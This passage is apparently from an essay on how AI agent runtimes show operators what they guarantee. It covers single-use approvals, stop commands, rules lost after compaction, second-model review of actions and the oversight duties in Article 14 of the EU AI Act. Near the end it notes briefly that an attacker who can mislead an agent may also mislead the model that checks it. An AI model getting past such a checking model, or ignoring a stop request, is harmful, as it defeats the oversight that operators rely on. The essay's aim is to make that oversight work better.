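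A single "durable" badge would hide differences between toolkits. Khan compared five toolkits, found that no two had the same pattern of results, and so reports the results for each property separately.

Khan altered LangGraph's code in eight places, one at a time, to check whether the tests would detect the changes, and they caught all eight. Khan picked places already known to matter, so this doesn't show that the tests would catch a fault elsewhere. Tests of the toolkit also can't show where a particular developer put a payment, so checking that requires a test of the finished agent.

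A runtime should also report when it refuses an answer. Khan's six properties allow LangGraph to ignore a late second answer silently, which Khan names as a gap. The optional repair that lets only one program claim an approval instead returns a named error before the step runs. An interface could turn that error into "You already approved this at 3:14 from your phone. This second answer changed nothing."

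### Changing the runtime instead of explaining it

Engineers can also change the runtime to make the operator's belief true. If operators expect one approval to cause one refund, engineers can build a runtime that claims each approval only once. They can also make it restore the operator's rules after each compaction and treat "please stop" as a command to stop.

Making the runtime behave as operators expect is better than explaining how it differs when nearly everyone holds the same belief, the runtime controls the outcome, and no one would want the opposite. Approvals meet all three conditions. If an operator double-clicks during a slow refund, a runtime that ignores the second click and reports that it did so helps more than any notice could.

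The overhead of a stronger guarantee varies. Khan's add-on for LangGraph, which makes a changed answer take effect, altered the time per run by less than 5%. The durable execution engine DBOS passed all of Khan's tests, but it processes answers several times more slowly, and using it means rebuilding the workflow around another system. The delay is worth accepting for a tool that moves money, but a developer whose agent only drafts text may reasonably choose the weaker guarantee and label it as such.

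No runtime can make all of its operators' beliefs true, since it can't, for example, unsend an email. Khan notes that even Temporal, a well-known durable execution engine, runs outside actions at least once and relies on the developer's idempotency key to prevent duplicates. Operators may also want opposite things from the same action, as when one closes a laptop to stop the agent and another expects it to keep working overnight. One of them will be wrong about what happens unless the screen shows what closing the laptop does.

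Partial repairs can also leave a belief true most of the time, which makes the exceptions harder to notice. After OpenClaw's update, more ways of saying "stop" ended a run, but some still did not. Khan's approval repair has an exception for requests that only display a paused run. A runtime with either repair still needs to show operators these exceptions.

### Objections to showing more

Documentation often covers a runtime's fixed rules, and nobody needs a daily notice that a loop expires after seven days. But an operator can't learn from a manual whether last night's summary kept a rule, or whether the mail server finished a deletion. Manuals can also be ambiguous. Khan found that LangGraph's documentation describes returning to an old checkpoint both as starting a new branch and as replaying the old one.

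The most serious objection is that operators will ignore the extra notices. tianpan.co (2026) compares approval prompts to cookie banners and browser warnings, which people learn to dismiss. Even pilots missed many of the mode changes that their displays highlighted. Better prompts also require more attention. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants took 17 seconds longer per decision with the best screen than with the plain one, or 28 minutes over 100 requests, and rated the work as much more demanding.

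The objection is strong against adding prompts but weaker against a status screen that appears only when the operator has already stopped to decide something, such as whether to press Continue. Narrower permissions, as in ConLeash, can also remove some prompts and leave operators more attention for the rest. But none of these studies followed people through weeks of ordinary use, so it is unknown how quickly operators would stop reading a status screen.

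A runtime can keep its displayed guarantees current by reading the next run and the expiry date from the scheduler's own record. Claude Code's rules for scheduled tasks changed several times in 2026, and hand-written help text would have gone out of date each time. After an update, the runtime could also list the guarantees that have changed since the operator's last run. Frequent changes are a bigger problem when operators rely on training and experience, which go out of date without anyone noticing.

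Runtimes will still need to show what they guarantee as models improve. Better models may well write better summaries, follow rules more reliably and check for backups before declaring data lost, but they can't fix faults in the code around them, such as the one Khan found in how LangGraph handles a changed answer.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, add that some decisions depend on facts that only the user has, such as which files are private, and that an attacker who can mislead an agent may also be able to mislead the model that checks it. They also argue from practice. Of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, 15 asked people to approve actions while the agent worked, and none relied on a model to check each action against the user's original request. The argument from practice has weakened, since Claude Code's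 terminal sessions now start in a mode where a second model reviews most actions. Wide use of approvals also doesn't show that they work well, and the paper itself complains of users becoming "OK-button machines". But even a stronger model would lack the facts that only the user has. An operator who delegates approvals to a model also needs to know which actions still require a person's approval.

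### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Finally, they must be able to override the output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

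Under Article 14, a provider would find it hard to argue that overseers understand a system's limitations if they can't tell what is still running after a stop, even though the article doesn't prescribe a display or mention checkpoints and queues. The phrase "safe state" is close to Yan's second requirement, because an agent that halts halfway through a batch of payments has stopped but may not be in a safe state.

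The duty depends on a system's purpose, not on whether it is an agent. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products, as well as systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The list would normally cover an agent that screens job applications but not one that tidies a private inbox. Under Article 26, an organization using a high-risk system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

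As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these rules from August 2, 2026 for the listed purposes and from August 2, 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Because the dates may have changed, a provider has to check the Act as amended to find out when the duty binds a particular system.
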